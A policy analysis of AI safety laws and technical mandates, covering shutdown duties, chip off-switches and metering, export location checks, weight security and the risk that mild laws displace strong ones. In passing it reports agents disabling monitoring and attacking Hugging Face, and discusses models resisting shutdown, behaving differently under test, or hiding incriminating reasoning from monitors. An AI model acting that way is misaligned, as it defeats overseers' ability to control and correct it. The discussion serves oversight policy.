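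Legislators can write either kind of rule in a sentence, even if no one knows how to comply. The EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "correctly interpret" the output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the act sets no standard for how accurate the interpretation must be and no method of checking it. A company could supply a heat map of the inputs that seemed to matter most and claim to have complied, even if the map showed little about what the model had computed.

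An architectural mandate that requires something that doesn't exist can do much more damage than a disclosure law with the same flaw, which only gets the state a document with little in it. If chipmakers may sell only chips containing a part that nobody has designed, the law bans all chip sales until somebody designs it. Regulators would probably decline to enforce such a rule, and it would then have no effect.

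### Shutting down a model

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to promptly stop training a covered model and shut down every copy they controlled. Legislators left this requirement out of SB 53.

A shutdown requirement is feasible today for models on the developer's own servers, as Anthropic's rapid withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 showed. But Americans lost access too, although the order covered only foreign nationals. A company that can only shut off a model entirely will hesitate to do so, especially if hospitals or power companies rely on it. A good mandate would therefore also require the ability to cut off a single customer or a single function, such as writing and running code.

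Copies that other people hold are much harder to shut down, because anyone who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights can run it on their own computers without any connection to the developer. SB 1047 therefore limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. That was fair to developers, but it left out the copies that would be hardest to stop in an emergency. A duty to shut down every copy would have effectively banned publishing weights, since no developer could comply after publication.

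A regulator could test most of what a developer controls. It could order a shutdown drill and measure how long all the servers take to stop responding. It could compare the developer's list of model copies with the records of its cloud suppliers and any partners that host the model. It could also check whether programs the model's agents had started on other machines kept running, and whether staff with authority to order a shutdown answered the phone at night.

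A shutdown drill can't reveal whether someone has stolen a copy of the model. It also can't prove that the model would never interfere with its own shutdown, because a model that behaves well in a drill may behave differently in a real emergency. OpenAI has reported that agents it used internally were able to disable monitoring, so the shutdown controls should run on systems the model cannot change. An inspector can check that separation directly.

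A shutdown requirement is one of the few rules on how models and chips are built that could start about as soon as a disclosure requirement. The large developers already have most of the controls, and a regulator could verify them within days of the start date. But no one can foresee when a regulator could verify shutdown for copies outside the developer's control.

### Twenty hardware mechanisms

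Some researchers would build the off-switch into the chip, where it could stop a stolen model as well as a legitimate one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security circuits made from standard components. In this design, which Ansari describes in detail, thousands of circuits each control part of the chip's essential logic and work only with a cryptographic license that an authority regularly renews. If the license expires, the circuits shut down and the chip stops working.

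The authority that issues the licenses could also shut down another country's computing. Ansari thinks the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political, because few countries would accept an off switch controlled by the United States.

Off-switches are one of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy. Seven monitor how people use chips, six verify claims about that use, and seven enforce rules. Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The table gives one example from each level.

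| Level | Meaning | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or commercial system exists | Cloud companies' billing records | Coverage of developers' own data centers, and a way to combine records from several providers |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Software that checks a chip's location from signal delays | Proof that it withstands organized deception |
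| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, which counts a chip's operations | Security against the chip's owner |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Training runs that can start only with several parties' cryptographic approval | Nearly everything, including what happens if one party doesn't answer |

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power they draw. They need this information to bill customers and detect fraud, so a law requiring them to keep it and show it to a regulator could take effect within months.

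On-chip metering would fill the gaps in those records. Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest adapts counters already in Nvidia's H100 chip, but engineers built them to find faults, and a chip's owner can access them through its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware). The second uses the same small circuits as the off-switch. Ten thousand of these circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would take up 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defenses against tampering. The third uses a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

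The right meter design depends on whom the regulator distrusts. A company trying to avoid a reporting duty would mostly rely on software tricks, and existing chip security could in principle stop many of them. A government could take chips apart in a laboratory, but Ansari argues that even then a meter doesn't have to be tamper-proof if inspectors can find evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections. Ansari therefore suggests adapted counters for domestic regulation and sealed processors for international agreements. A legislature interested in a handful of domestic developers could probably have a usable meter years before treaty inspectors do.

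In Ansari's summary table, eight of the 20 mechanisms have at least one version at the top level of maturity. Most of these eight are forms of monitoring or administrative controls such as export licensing. The mechanisms that would let rival governments check each other's training runs are among the least mature.

Installing meters that record how much computation chips perform might take a decade, but an inspector could then read the total in minutes, without trusting the developer's estimate of how busy its chips were. Disclosure duties start quickly but are hard to check.

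### When metering could arrive

Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop metering, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have it. If the work started in January 2027, development would end between July 2028 and January 2031, and enough chips would have metering between July 2032 and January 2035.

The development figure comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, but there it covers only the hardest part of the work, making the hardware secure against tampering. The report estimated that this would take 18 months to 4 years and assumed "involved technical effort" from leading firms. CNAS thought that AI chips already had many of the other necessary functions and that moderate effort could supply the rest. Ansari credits the deployment figure to the same report, but CNAS's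 published summary doesn't include one.

The estimate could easily be too short. Nearly three years later, the leading firms do not seem to have begun the effort that CNAS assumed. The best-known project on sealed processors received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month, but nobody was actively working on it by early 2026, according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an analysis by an independent forecaster. The forecaster also reads the full CNAS report as allowing 4 to 8 years for chips that could resist attacks by a state.

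Other problems lie outside the meter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protecting chip owners' secrets and the wide variety of chips and networks among the open challenges. Inspectors would also need to know that the factory had built the chip as designed. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique can give enough protection against tampering during design and manufacture.

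Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy of controls on models in use suggests a longer wait. It describes its readiness scale as identical to the April one, but puts "requires R&D" at roughly 5 to 10 years. The table applies each estimate to work starting in January 2027, with the same 4 years for deployment.

| Development time | Development ends | Deployment ends |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months to 4 years (April taxonomy) | July 2028 to January 2031 | July 2032 to January 2035 |
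| 4 to 8 years (the forecaster's reading of CNAS, for tamper-proof chips) | January 2031 to January 2035 | January 2035 to January 2039 |
| 5 to 10 years (September definition of "requires R&D") | January 2032 to January 2037 | January 2036 to January 2041 |

The result could also come faster if AI speeds up chip design or a frightened government pays for a crash program. Deployment may also take less than four years, because frontier developers buy the newest chips. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year, chips sold before the mandate would provide only a quarter of the total after two years and a sixteenth after four. A regulator concerned only with the largest training runs could ignore most of the older chips.

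The range from 2032 to 2035 is best read as an estimate for a serious industrial program, and each year without one delays both dates by a year. Waiting could also make rules harder to impose. TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate the manufacture of advanced chips, so a few allied governments can set rules for nearly all of these chips. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop the mechanisms.

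CNAS suggested installing the security features before deciding how to use them. Legislators could then respond to a new danger with a software update instead of waiting for a new generation of chips. Buyers would have to trust every future government with that power, and foreign buyers in particular may refuse. CNAS also proposed giving chipmakers easier access to export markets if they built in the features, so some of the work could start without a mandate.

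### Checking where exported chips are

Location verification is the hardware requirement closest to becoming law. It would help the United States find AI chips smuggled to China. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025.

One way to verify a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. If the server were in Singapore, that reply time would rule out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away. A slow reply does not show that a chip is far away, since a congested network can also cause a delay. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would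 be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

However, the bill prescribes a result. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, stresses that it mandates no specific technology and allows on-site audits as an alternative. Chipmakers could therefore comply even if timing signals worked badly. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that also did not require kill switches and left more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips remotely, to a feasibility study.

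The industry has given two accounts of whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. But in December 2025 Nvidia announced a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in.

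The Action Fund and the trade groups may both be partly right. The Action Fund says prototypes already run on H100 chips. That shows the method works, but not that it would work reliably in data centers around the world. Trade groups want proof at global scale before any mandate, but nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it. A first year of the mandate in which failed checks led to inspections instead of penalties would provide the evidence.

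By early December the bill had a good chance of passing as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Lawmakers were considering adding three chip-security bills, including this one. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott approved three bills and was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. The final text was not yet public, and none of the three was law.

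If the Chip Security Act became law on 31 December 2026, it would have taken 595 days to enact. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require the first security mechanisms on exported chips. The department would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so those might not apply until the end of 2030.

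Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the original bill allowed only 180 days for the first step and a year for the assessment. The original also said Commerce "shall" require suitable stronger mechanisms, whereas the new version says it "may." Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text supports these points. It also supports Rehman's complaint that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without saying they must be unannounced, since a smuggler who knows the date of an inspection could prepare for it.

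The act covers only exported chips, so regulators would learn nothing from it about training runs inside the United States. Its main value for AI safety would be indirect. If Commerce chose on-chip reporting over audits, chipmakers would have to build a secure way for a chip to identify itself and report to an outsider, which a meter would also need.

### Protecting model weights

A developer can't shut down a stolen model, so the effectiveness of a shutdown duty depends on how well the weights are protected. SB 53 only requires large developers to follow their own plans for protecting unreleased weights. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has gone further by requiring adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and the infrastructure they run on.

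The European rule was quick to write because it requires "adequate" security, but it doesn't specify an attacker. Security that stops a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence service, and protection against an intelligence service would cost far more and inconvenience researchers every day. Legislators could name the attacker that developers must be able to resist, but regulators would still need a way to check whether they can. A regulator could hire experts to attempt a theft. A successful attempt would clearly show that the security was inadequate, but if the experts failed, a better-funded team might still succeed.

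Some individual safeguards are much easier to check. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it out takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about nine days if outgoing data is limited to 10 megabits per second, which is long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data as part of its stricter safeguards in May 2025. An inspector needs only an afternoon to verify such a limit and count the employees who can copy the weights. Neither check covers every way to steal the weights, but legislators could require both with a few months' notice.

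Other designs are not ready. Some chips can keep data encrypted or isolated even from the computer's owner, which would make weights harder to steal while a model is running. Ansari wrote in April that this protection did not yet work across many AI chips at once, although Nvidia had suggested adding it in its next generation. Frontier training needs thousands of chips, so requiring the protection immediately would have stopped frontier training.

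### Controls on models in use

Ansari's September taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms for governing models after training, such as controls on what AI agents may do. It rates 15 as deployable because they rely on technology that major providers already use commercially. In April, eight mechanisms received the top rating. But the September rating doesn't require the technology to be reliable enough for a regulator.

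How well the mechanisms work also depends heavily on who runs the model. Ansari found none adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. Further training can remove safeguards inside a model but leave controls in the surrounding platform intact. The ratings assume a commercial provider, so they don't apply to someone running downloaded weights at home. A mandate on platform controls could therefore start soon and would cover most ordinary customers, but like a shutdown duty, it would miss copies run outside those platforms.

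One of the 20 mechanisms is readable reasoning. Many frontier models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a person or another model can search those steps for signs of deception. A law could require developers to keep the reasoning in ordinary language and store it for investigators. Developers whose models already write out their reasoning could comply almost immediately.

It is less clear what compliance would achieve, because the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. A tester can delete or change part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it never does, the written reasoning probably had no effect on the answer. Even a model that passes this test may learn to leave out incriminating reasoning, particularly if the developer trains it to produce reasoning that looks good. A second rater checked seven of Ansari's 20 ratings and disagreed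 on two, including readable reasoning, which the second rater considered less ready than Ansari did.

A rule requiring models to reason in plain language could also come to limit their performance, if developers find that models work better when they reason in internal numbers that nobody can read. This is a reason to adopt the rule early, before companies depend on unreadable reasoning. The European Commission's questions in November about models becoming harder to monitor suggest that there may already be less time to do so.

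### Evidence from inside and mathematical proof

Probes of a model's internal computations can detect things that don't show in its output. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment on large reasoning models in which the internal signal for refusing a request fell sharply just before the model began its answer. A tester who saw only the answer would not have known that the model had been about to refuse.

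A full explanation of how a model works is much further away. Models store more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron can help represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers have tried to separate the concepts with tools called sparse autoencoders, but several studies that Seth and Sankarapu cite found that these tools did worse than simple probes on practical tasks. Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, while Anthropic has continued to report progress.

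By late 2026, researchers had used methods that examine a model's internals to find particular hidden behaviors, but nobody had used them to show that a frontier model had no hidden objectives. A law could quickly give evaluators useful access to a model's internals, but if it also required a clean result, there would be no agreed definition of one.

Mathematical proof would offer much stronger assurance. It would require a precise description of the system, a precise statement of what must never happen, and a proof that it cannot happen in the system as described. AI systems have become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the proof may no longer be the main obstacle. Stating what must never happen is harder, because nobody knows how to express "will not help anyone build a biological weapon" as a formula covering every conversation a model might have. No developer appears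 to have published a proof of that kind of safety for a frontier model.

Proofs about the software around a model are more realistic. Engineers proved years ago that seL4, a small operating-system core, meets its specification. A developer could use similar methods to verify the part of a test environment that blocks outside connections. Requiring this would address the kind of failure behind the attack on Hugging Face, but the proof would hold only if staff set the system up correctly. Anthropic says its contractor had not done so.

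### Banning kinds of system

The most drastic architectural mandate is a ban on building a certain kind of system. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It has not become law. The libertarian magazine Reason, which generally opposes such rules, argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use.

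Bans can take effect quickly because nobody has to build anything to comply. The EU AI Act's prohibitions on practices such as social scoring applied from 2 February 2025, 234 days after the act's adoption and six months before its duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission published guidelines explaining the prohibitions two days after they took effect. But the act mostly bans uses of AI, which can be traced through victims, customers and records. A ban on a model's trait requires someone to judge what the model can or would do before it does it.

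Some traits are easier to test for than others. If a law banned models that can copy themselves to other computers without help, one successful demonstration would show that a model violated it. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, and a developer might learn only after training that it had already built such a system. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it prohibits.

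The outcome would then depend largely on who had the burden of proof. If the government had to prove that a model had a banned trait, it could act against a company that boasted of the trait or discussed it in internal emails, but it could do little against a company that kept quiet. If developers had to prove that the trait was absent, none could rule out a hidden one, so the ban would cover every frontier model. That version would be easier to enforce because officials wouldn't need a test, but it would amount to a moratorium on frontier development. Legislators who wanted a moratorium could write it more honestly as a cap on training compute.

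A ban on conduct avoids part of this difficulty. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Even without an agreed test for that ability, a law could prohibit developers from letting AI systems change a frontier model's training code without a named employee's approval. Investigators could check the company's records for these approvals, and an employee who saw someone skip one could report it without judging whether the model was superintelligent.

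## Do quick measures displace slower and stronger ones?

Congress could probably agree on who must approve changes to a frontier model's training code long before it could agree on a moratorium. Supporters of a moratorium might oppose the narrower rule for fear that Congress would pass it and then consider the subject closed. They would be worried about displacement, which occurs when adopting one measure delays a stronger one or makes it less likely.

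The argument that quick AI safety measures displace stronger ones has four premises:

1. Quick measures tend to be less consequential than slow ones.
2. Political attention and expert staff are limited, and quick and slow measures draw on the same supply.
3. Adopting a quick measure makes a stronger one less likely or later.
4. Without the quick measure, the stronger one would have had a better chance.

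The last premise matters because a quick law can reduce interest in a stronger one without changing whether the stronger one is enacted. If legislators lose interest in audits after they pass a disclosure law, but the governor would have vetoed an audit requirement anyway, the disclosure law did not prevent that requirement.

### Are quick measures weaker?

Measures that can be mandated quickly are usually weaker. Large developers had 94 days to prepare for California's disclosure duties, which let each company decide what its safety framework contains. Illinois gave them 544 days to prepare for audits, and chips that meter their own computation are unlikely to be widespread before 2032. A measure's weakness also helps it pass quickly, because companies have little reason to fight a bill that demands little of them.

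Not all quick measures are weak. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 was very fast and drastic, and a duty to be able to shut down a model could start about as soon as a disclosure duty. Some slow measures also achieve little. Four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, a law on reporting cyberattacks, companies still did not have to report anything under it.

One bill can contain both quick and slow measures. Illinois enacted incident reporting and audits together, 56 days after the bill's AI text first appeared. Legislators have to choose between the two kinds only if opponents will accept the quick measures but not the slow ones, or if the slow ones need a separate bill.

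### Do they compete for attention and staff?

Expert staff are scarce, so officials who spend time reading safety frameworks have less time to design tests for loss of control. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate models, write standards, certify assessors, coordinate with other governments and measure how far AI is speeding up its own development. Khan points out that all of this work is scientifically immature and needs the same few experts. New agencies often underdeliver when they try to build several such functions at once.

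Hagmann, Liao and colleagues argue in *Costly Distractions* that policies aimed at individual behavior compete with systemic reforms for the limited attention of the public and policymakers. In their experiments, people who had just read about individual measures, such as encouraging better habits, then proposed more individual measures than systemic ones. AI laws differ because weak and strong versions both regulate companies, so a legislator who has spent months on disclosure may find audits easier to understand.

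Attention and staff can also grow. By early December 2026, less than five months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Congress had three major proposals that would let officials block dangerous models. The technologists California's attorney general plans to hire could later help enforce stronger laws. Competition for staff is therefore most serious in the first year or two after a law passes, before an agency can recruit.

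### Does a mild policy reduce support for a strong one?

Legislators may feel that a mild law has dealt with a problem. The closest experimental evidence comes from climate policy. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments testing whether support for a carbon tax of $40 per ton would fall if people could also choose a "nudge." The nudge would automatically enroll households in a renewable electricity plan, which they could leave.

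In the basic design, participants imagined they were policymakers. Half could choose only between the tax and doing nothing. The rest could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge. One experiment in the table, with graduates of a public policy school, varied the order of the questions instead of the options.

| Participants and design | Support for the tax without the nudge | Support with the nudge |
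|---|---|---|
| 201 people, basic design | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people, same design repeated | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people, with the tax's costs emphasized | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people, costs emphasized, in a new experiment | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people, with a nudge about retirement saving instead | 44% | 44% |
| 321 policy graduates | 76% when asked about the tax first | 59% when asked about the nudge first |

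Support fell in every comparison that used the energy nudge, although chance could explain the small drops in the second and third rows. The retirement nudge had no effect, which suggests people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies. The result for policy graduates is especially relevant because more than half of those surveyed had worked in jobs that involved public policy.

In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70 percent when the tax came first and 60 percent when the nudge came first. Support for the tax rose to 72 percent when the researchers also explained how little the nudge would achieve, and support for the nudge barely changed. Ho told the public broadcaster WSKG (2019) that it helped to present the nudge as "a good start, but we need to do more."

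Other researchers have not consistently found this effect. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, ran two experiments. In one, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated ten climate policies, of which two, five or eight were systemic and the rest individual, depending on their group. In the other, about 625 Australian adults rated eight individual measures or eight systemic ones, or took a science quiz. Seeing more individual measures did not significantly reduce support for systemic policies in any group.

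The first of these experiments could easily have missed a real effect. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found an average drop of 0.30 standard deviations across their environmental experiments. The first experiment here had about 100 people per group, so a comparison between two groups would miss an effect of that size more than 40 percent of the time. The second had about 208 per group and would have detected it about 86 percent of the time, so its result is harder to dismiss.

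It was not a direct replication, however, because participants rated lists of policies and then answered questions about government action, whereas the participants in 2019 decided whether to adopt a particular tax alongside a particular nudge. Ghasemi and colleagues also review conflicting results from other studies. In one, recalling past environmental actions lowered support for a carbon tax, but the effect reversed when people considered how those actions reflected their values. Amanda Carrico, who co-wrote a review of 22 other studies, told WSKG that nudges overall do not undermine support for environmental policies, though the review did not look at specific kinds of policy.

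The 2019 design is closer to what legislators do, because they often consider a mild and a strong measure on the same subject together. But a carbon tax costs survey respondents money, which gives them a motive to believe that a free alternative will work. An audit costs OpenAI money, so voters have less reason to look for an alternative. Legislators who want to avoid a fight with the industry do have such a reason. These experiments make displacement plausible, but they measure opinions within minutes, while legislation takes months or years.

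### Do companies offer mild rules to avoid strict ones?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested whether voluntary environmental programs run by companies have a similar effect, using experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation, especially when every company in an industry took part.

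The White House Accord of September 2026 comes close to that condition, because its six signatories include most of the leading American developers. If the effect carries over to AI, the Accord is more likely than a state disclosure law to weaken demand for regulation. So far it has not stopped new proposals. The MONITOR Act and the outline of the SAFE AI Act both appeared within ten weeks of the signing.

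Voluntary action can also have the opposite effect. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found in two studies that when companies announced changes to their practices, public support for a law requiring those changes could rise, depending on people's politics. One explanation is that people learn from the announcement that there is a problem that needs regulation, and infer that companies can afford to comply.

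Even clear evidence of a company's motive wouldn't show that its strategy worked. In Egorov and Harstad's mathematical model (*Private Politics and Public Regulation*), a company facing a public regulator restrains itself to head off public rules, and activists respond with boycotts to make those rules more likely. Such a company has the most reason to offer a mild measure when it believes a strict rule might pass. Mild measures would therefore tend to appear alongside serious strict proposals, some of which would fail whatever the company did.

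OpenAI's positions on regulation fit more than one explanation. Its leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In 2026 the company supported the Illinois audit law, proposed a federal law that would displace state laws, and asked California to strengthen SB 53 after OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI were trying only to keep regulation weak, it probably would not have supported mandatory audits. It might have done all of these things because it expected audits eventually and wanted one set of rules instead of fifty.

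### Does weak evidence become the accepted standard?

A mild law can also affect later ones by establishing what counts as proof of safety. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient" that favors tests of a model's outward behavior over evidence from inside it, because companies want to release models quickly, governments want their own industries to stay competitive, and behavioral tests are easier to run. Once a law accepts those tests, later laws are likely to do the same. Seth and Sankarapu consider this a reasonable expectation but do not claim to have proved it.

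They write that SB 53 "kept the claims and dropped the teeth" of SB 1047. That overstates the change, since SB 53 allows civil penalties, but it did drop SB 1047's audits and shutdown duty. Their theory also does not easily explain Illinois, which borrowed most of California's text and then added audits.

The definition of a reportable incident is a better example. New York's legislators gave up a wider definition for California's narrow one. Illinois's legislature also adopted the narrow definition, in a bill it passed about two months before the Hugging Face attack exposed its weakness.

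This could happen again at a higher level. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop measurements of self-improving AI with the companies it measures, using figures those companies supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the measurement decides what counts as dangerous. If the companies helped write a lenient test, even a strict law from Congress to stop dangerous models could have little effect. Outside experts could revise the test without new legislation, but they would have to argue against a method that companies and officials already used.

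### Preemption

The other mechanisms depend on how people react to a mild law. Through preemption, a mild federal law can override stronger state laws on the same subject even if everyone still wants them.

OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism." Congress would adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws, give CAISI a formal role, and preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks." States could still legislate on matters such as child protection, energy and AI education. In its blueprint, OpenAI describes the state laws as a foundation for federal law and "not its endpoint." The blueprint also includes annual audits, and on paper it would be stronger than any of the three state laws.

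Congress can cancel state laws on the day a bill becomes law, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the evaluations that are supposed to replace them. Khan calls this timing gap the acute risk in the design. OpenAI says preemption should come with the federal framework "in place," but it doesn't specify whether that means enacted or working.

Suppose Congress passed such a law on 30 June 2027, with immediate preemption and federal duties that began 18 months later. California could no longer enforce its disclosure rules, and nothing would replace them for those 18 months. Illinois's audits, due to start on 1 January 2028, would never begin. Federal audits would start at the end of December 2028 at the earliest, so a law that required audits nationwide would delay the first ones by almost a year.

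Disputes over the scope of preemption could cause further delay. If Congress didn't define "the same frontier safety risks," companies and states could spend years in court over whether a rule on AI-assisted fraud, for example, was consumer protection or frontier safety. A state might hesitate to enforce its law until the courts decided.

Congress can avoid these problems by setting a minimum standard and letting states go further. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. By contrast, Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three leading federal proposals in early December would override stronger state laws. Under those proposals, a weak federal law could still reduce interest in state action, but it could not cancel Illinois's audits.

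That could change in negotiations, because companies want a single national rule and may offer their support in exchange for it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a federal standard is acceptable under the Illinois act only if it requires equally rigorous audits. This condition gives only limited protection, because no state can stop Congress from preempting its law.

California's and Illinois's laws both preempt city regulation of frontier AI, so San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, could not require audits on its own. This probably prevents little oversight, since few cities could afford to supervise a frontier developer.

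### The history of SB 1047

SB 1047 is the most often cited example of a strong AI safety law giving way to a weak one. The bill, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

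In August 2024 legislators weakened the bill by dropping a proposed regulator and restricting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Opponents still thought it went too far. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical," according to Mission Local, and some technology executives called its basis science fiction. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August.

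Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, without considering whether companies used them in risky settings. He also argued that it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. This second concern resembles the displacement argument, except that Newsom was worried about complacency after a strong law.

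SB 53 cannot have caused Newsom's veto of SB 1047, because Wiener introduced it 100 days later, but the expectation of a milder bill may have made the veto easier. Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month and announced that experts would help California develop a better approach, so he could reject the bill without appearing to reject regulation. But he had many other reasons to veto it, including opposition from the industry and from members of his own party.

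Some of those opponents were waiting for a better law. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he did not regret signing the letter, because the federal government should regulate AI. More than two years after the veto, there is still no comprehensive federal law. Here the prospect of a slower measure may have helped displace a faster one, the reverse of the usual complaint.

Displacement is more plausible within SB 53 itself, which lost its audit duty before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill. Dropping the audits helped legislators pass the disclosure duties quickly. They lost something by doing so only if Newsom would have signed a bill with audits, and he had vetoed one a year earlier.

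Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. After state officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53, Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it because that bill had several triggers. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that the criticism ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

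Wiener is probably right about reporting. SB 1047's final text gave developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Such incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI could have argued that the attack did not increase the risk of critical harm, but that would have been much harder than showing that nobody was hurt.

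It is less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by "about two years," which matches the gap between its audits and Illinois's. But an auditor hired in 2026 might not have finished by July, and a developer could pass an audit and still run a dangerous test. Wiener also had an interest in the answer, since he was running for Congress and campaigning on AI safety.

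The governor used an existing law to answer calls for a stronger one. The reply was weak because changing what counts as a reportable incident requires a new bill.

### From California to Illinois

The states' later laws seem to have built on the first quick measure rather than been displaced by it. California required disclosure in 2025, New York adopted similar rules with faster incident reporting in March 2026, and Illinois added annual audits that July. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a common template that has become a national standard in practice, because leading developers operate in all three states.

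New York fits this pattern less well than it appears to. The legislature passed its original bill in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, so California's law did not inspire it. Governor Hochul then insisted on keeping the bill close to California's law, so it lost its wider definition of an incident and its clause on distilled models. This is the clearest case of displacement in the record, because the governor used a weaker law as the limit for a stronger bill that both houses had already passed.

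Even so, SB 53 may have helped save New York's law. Without California's example, Hochul might have signed the stronger text, but she might also have vetoed it, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. Because major developers already followed SB 53, she could sign a version modeled on it with little political risk. New York's law also went beyond California's by keeping its 72-hour deadline and creating an office that can write further reporting rules.

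In Illinois, copying from SB 53 almost certainly sped up the bill, because it left the audit as the main new burden to negotiate.

The idea of audits probably did not come from SB 53, since Illinois and New York already had proposals for them before Newsom signed it. Other events may also explain why Illinois acted when it did. Anthropic announced Mythos a month before the AI text appeared, and the model's hacking abilities would have made a safety bill easier to pass whatever California had done.

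California's decision to drop audits did not delay them nationally. The audit requirement its legislators removed would have begun in 2030, while Illinois's begins in 2028 and covers much the same companies. A compromise in one state does less damage when other states can act. This is another reason federal preemption matters so much, since it would prevent one state from correcting another's omission.

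Illinois had no frontier AI law before it required audits, while California and New York, which already had disclosure laws, have not added the same requirement. We would expect this pattern if quick measures displaced stronger ones, but three states are far too few to establish that they do. A year after SB 53, California also passed SB 813, a law on independent safety assessments, so its first law evidently did not end interest in outside checks.

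### Is a weak law worth passing anyway?

Some advocates of a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI still support weak laws. They expect such laws to reduce the risk of extinction only slightly, but see indirect benefits. A ban would be easier to enforce if officials knew which companies can train advanced models. Published tests and protected whistleblowers could expose frightening behavior early enough for governments to respond. Politicians who have regulated AI once may be more willing to do it again.

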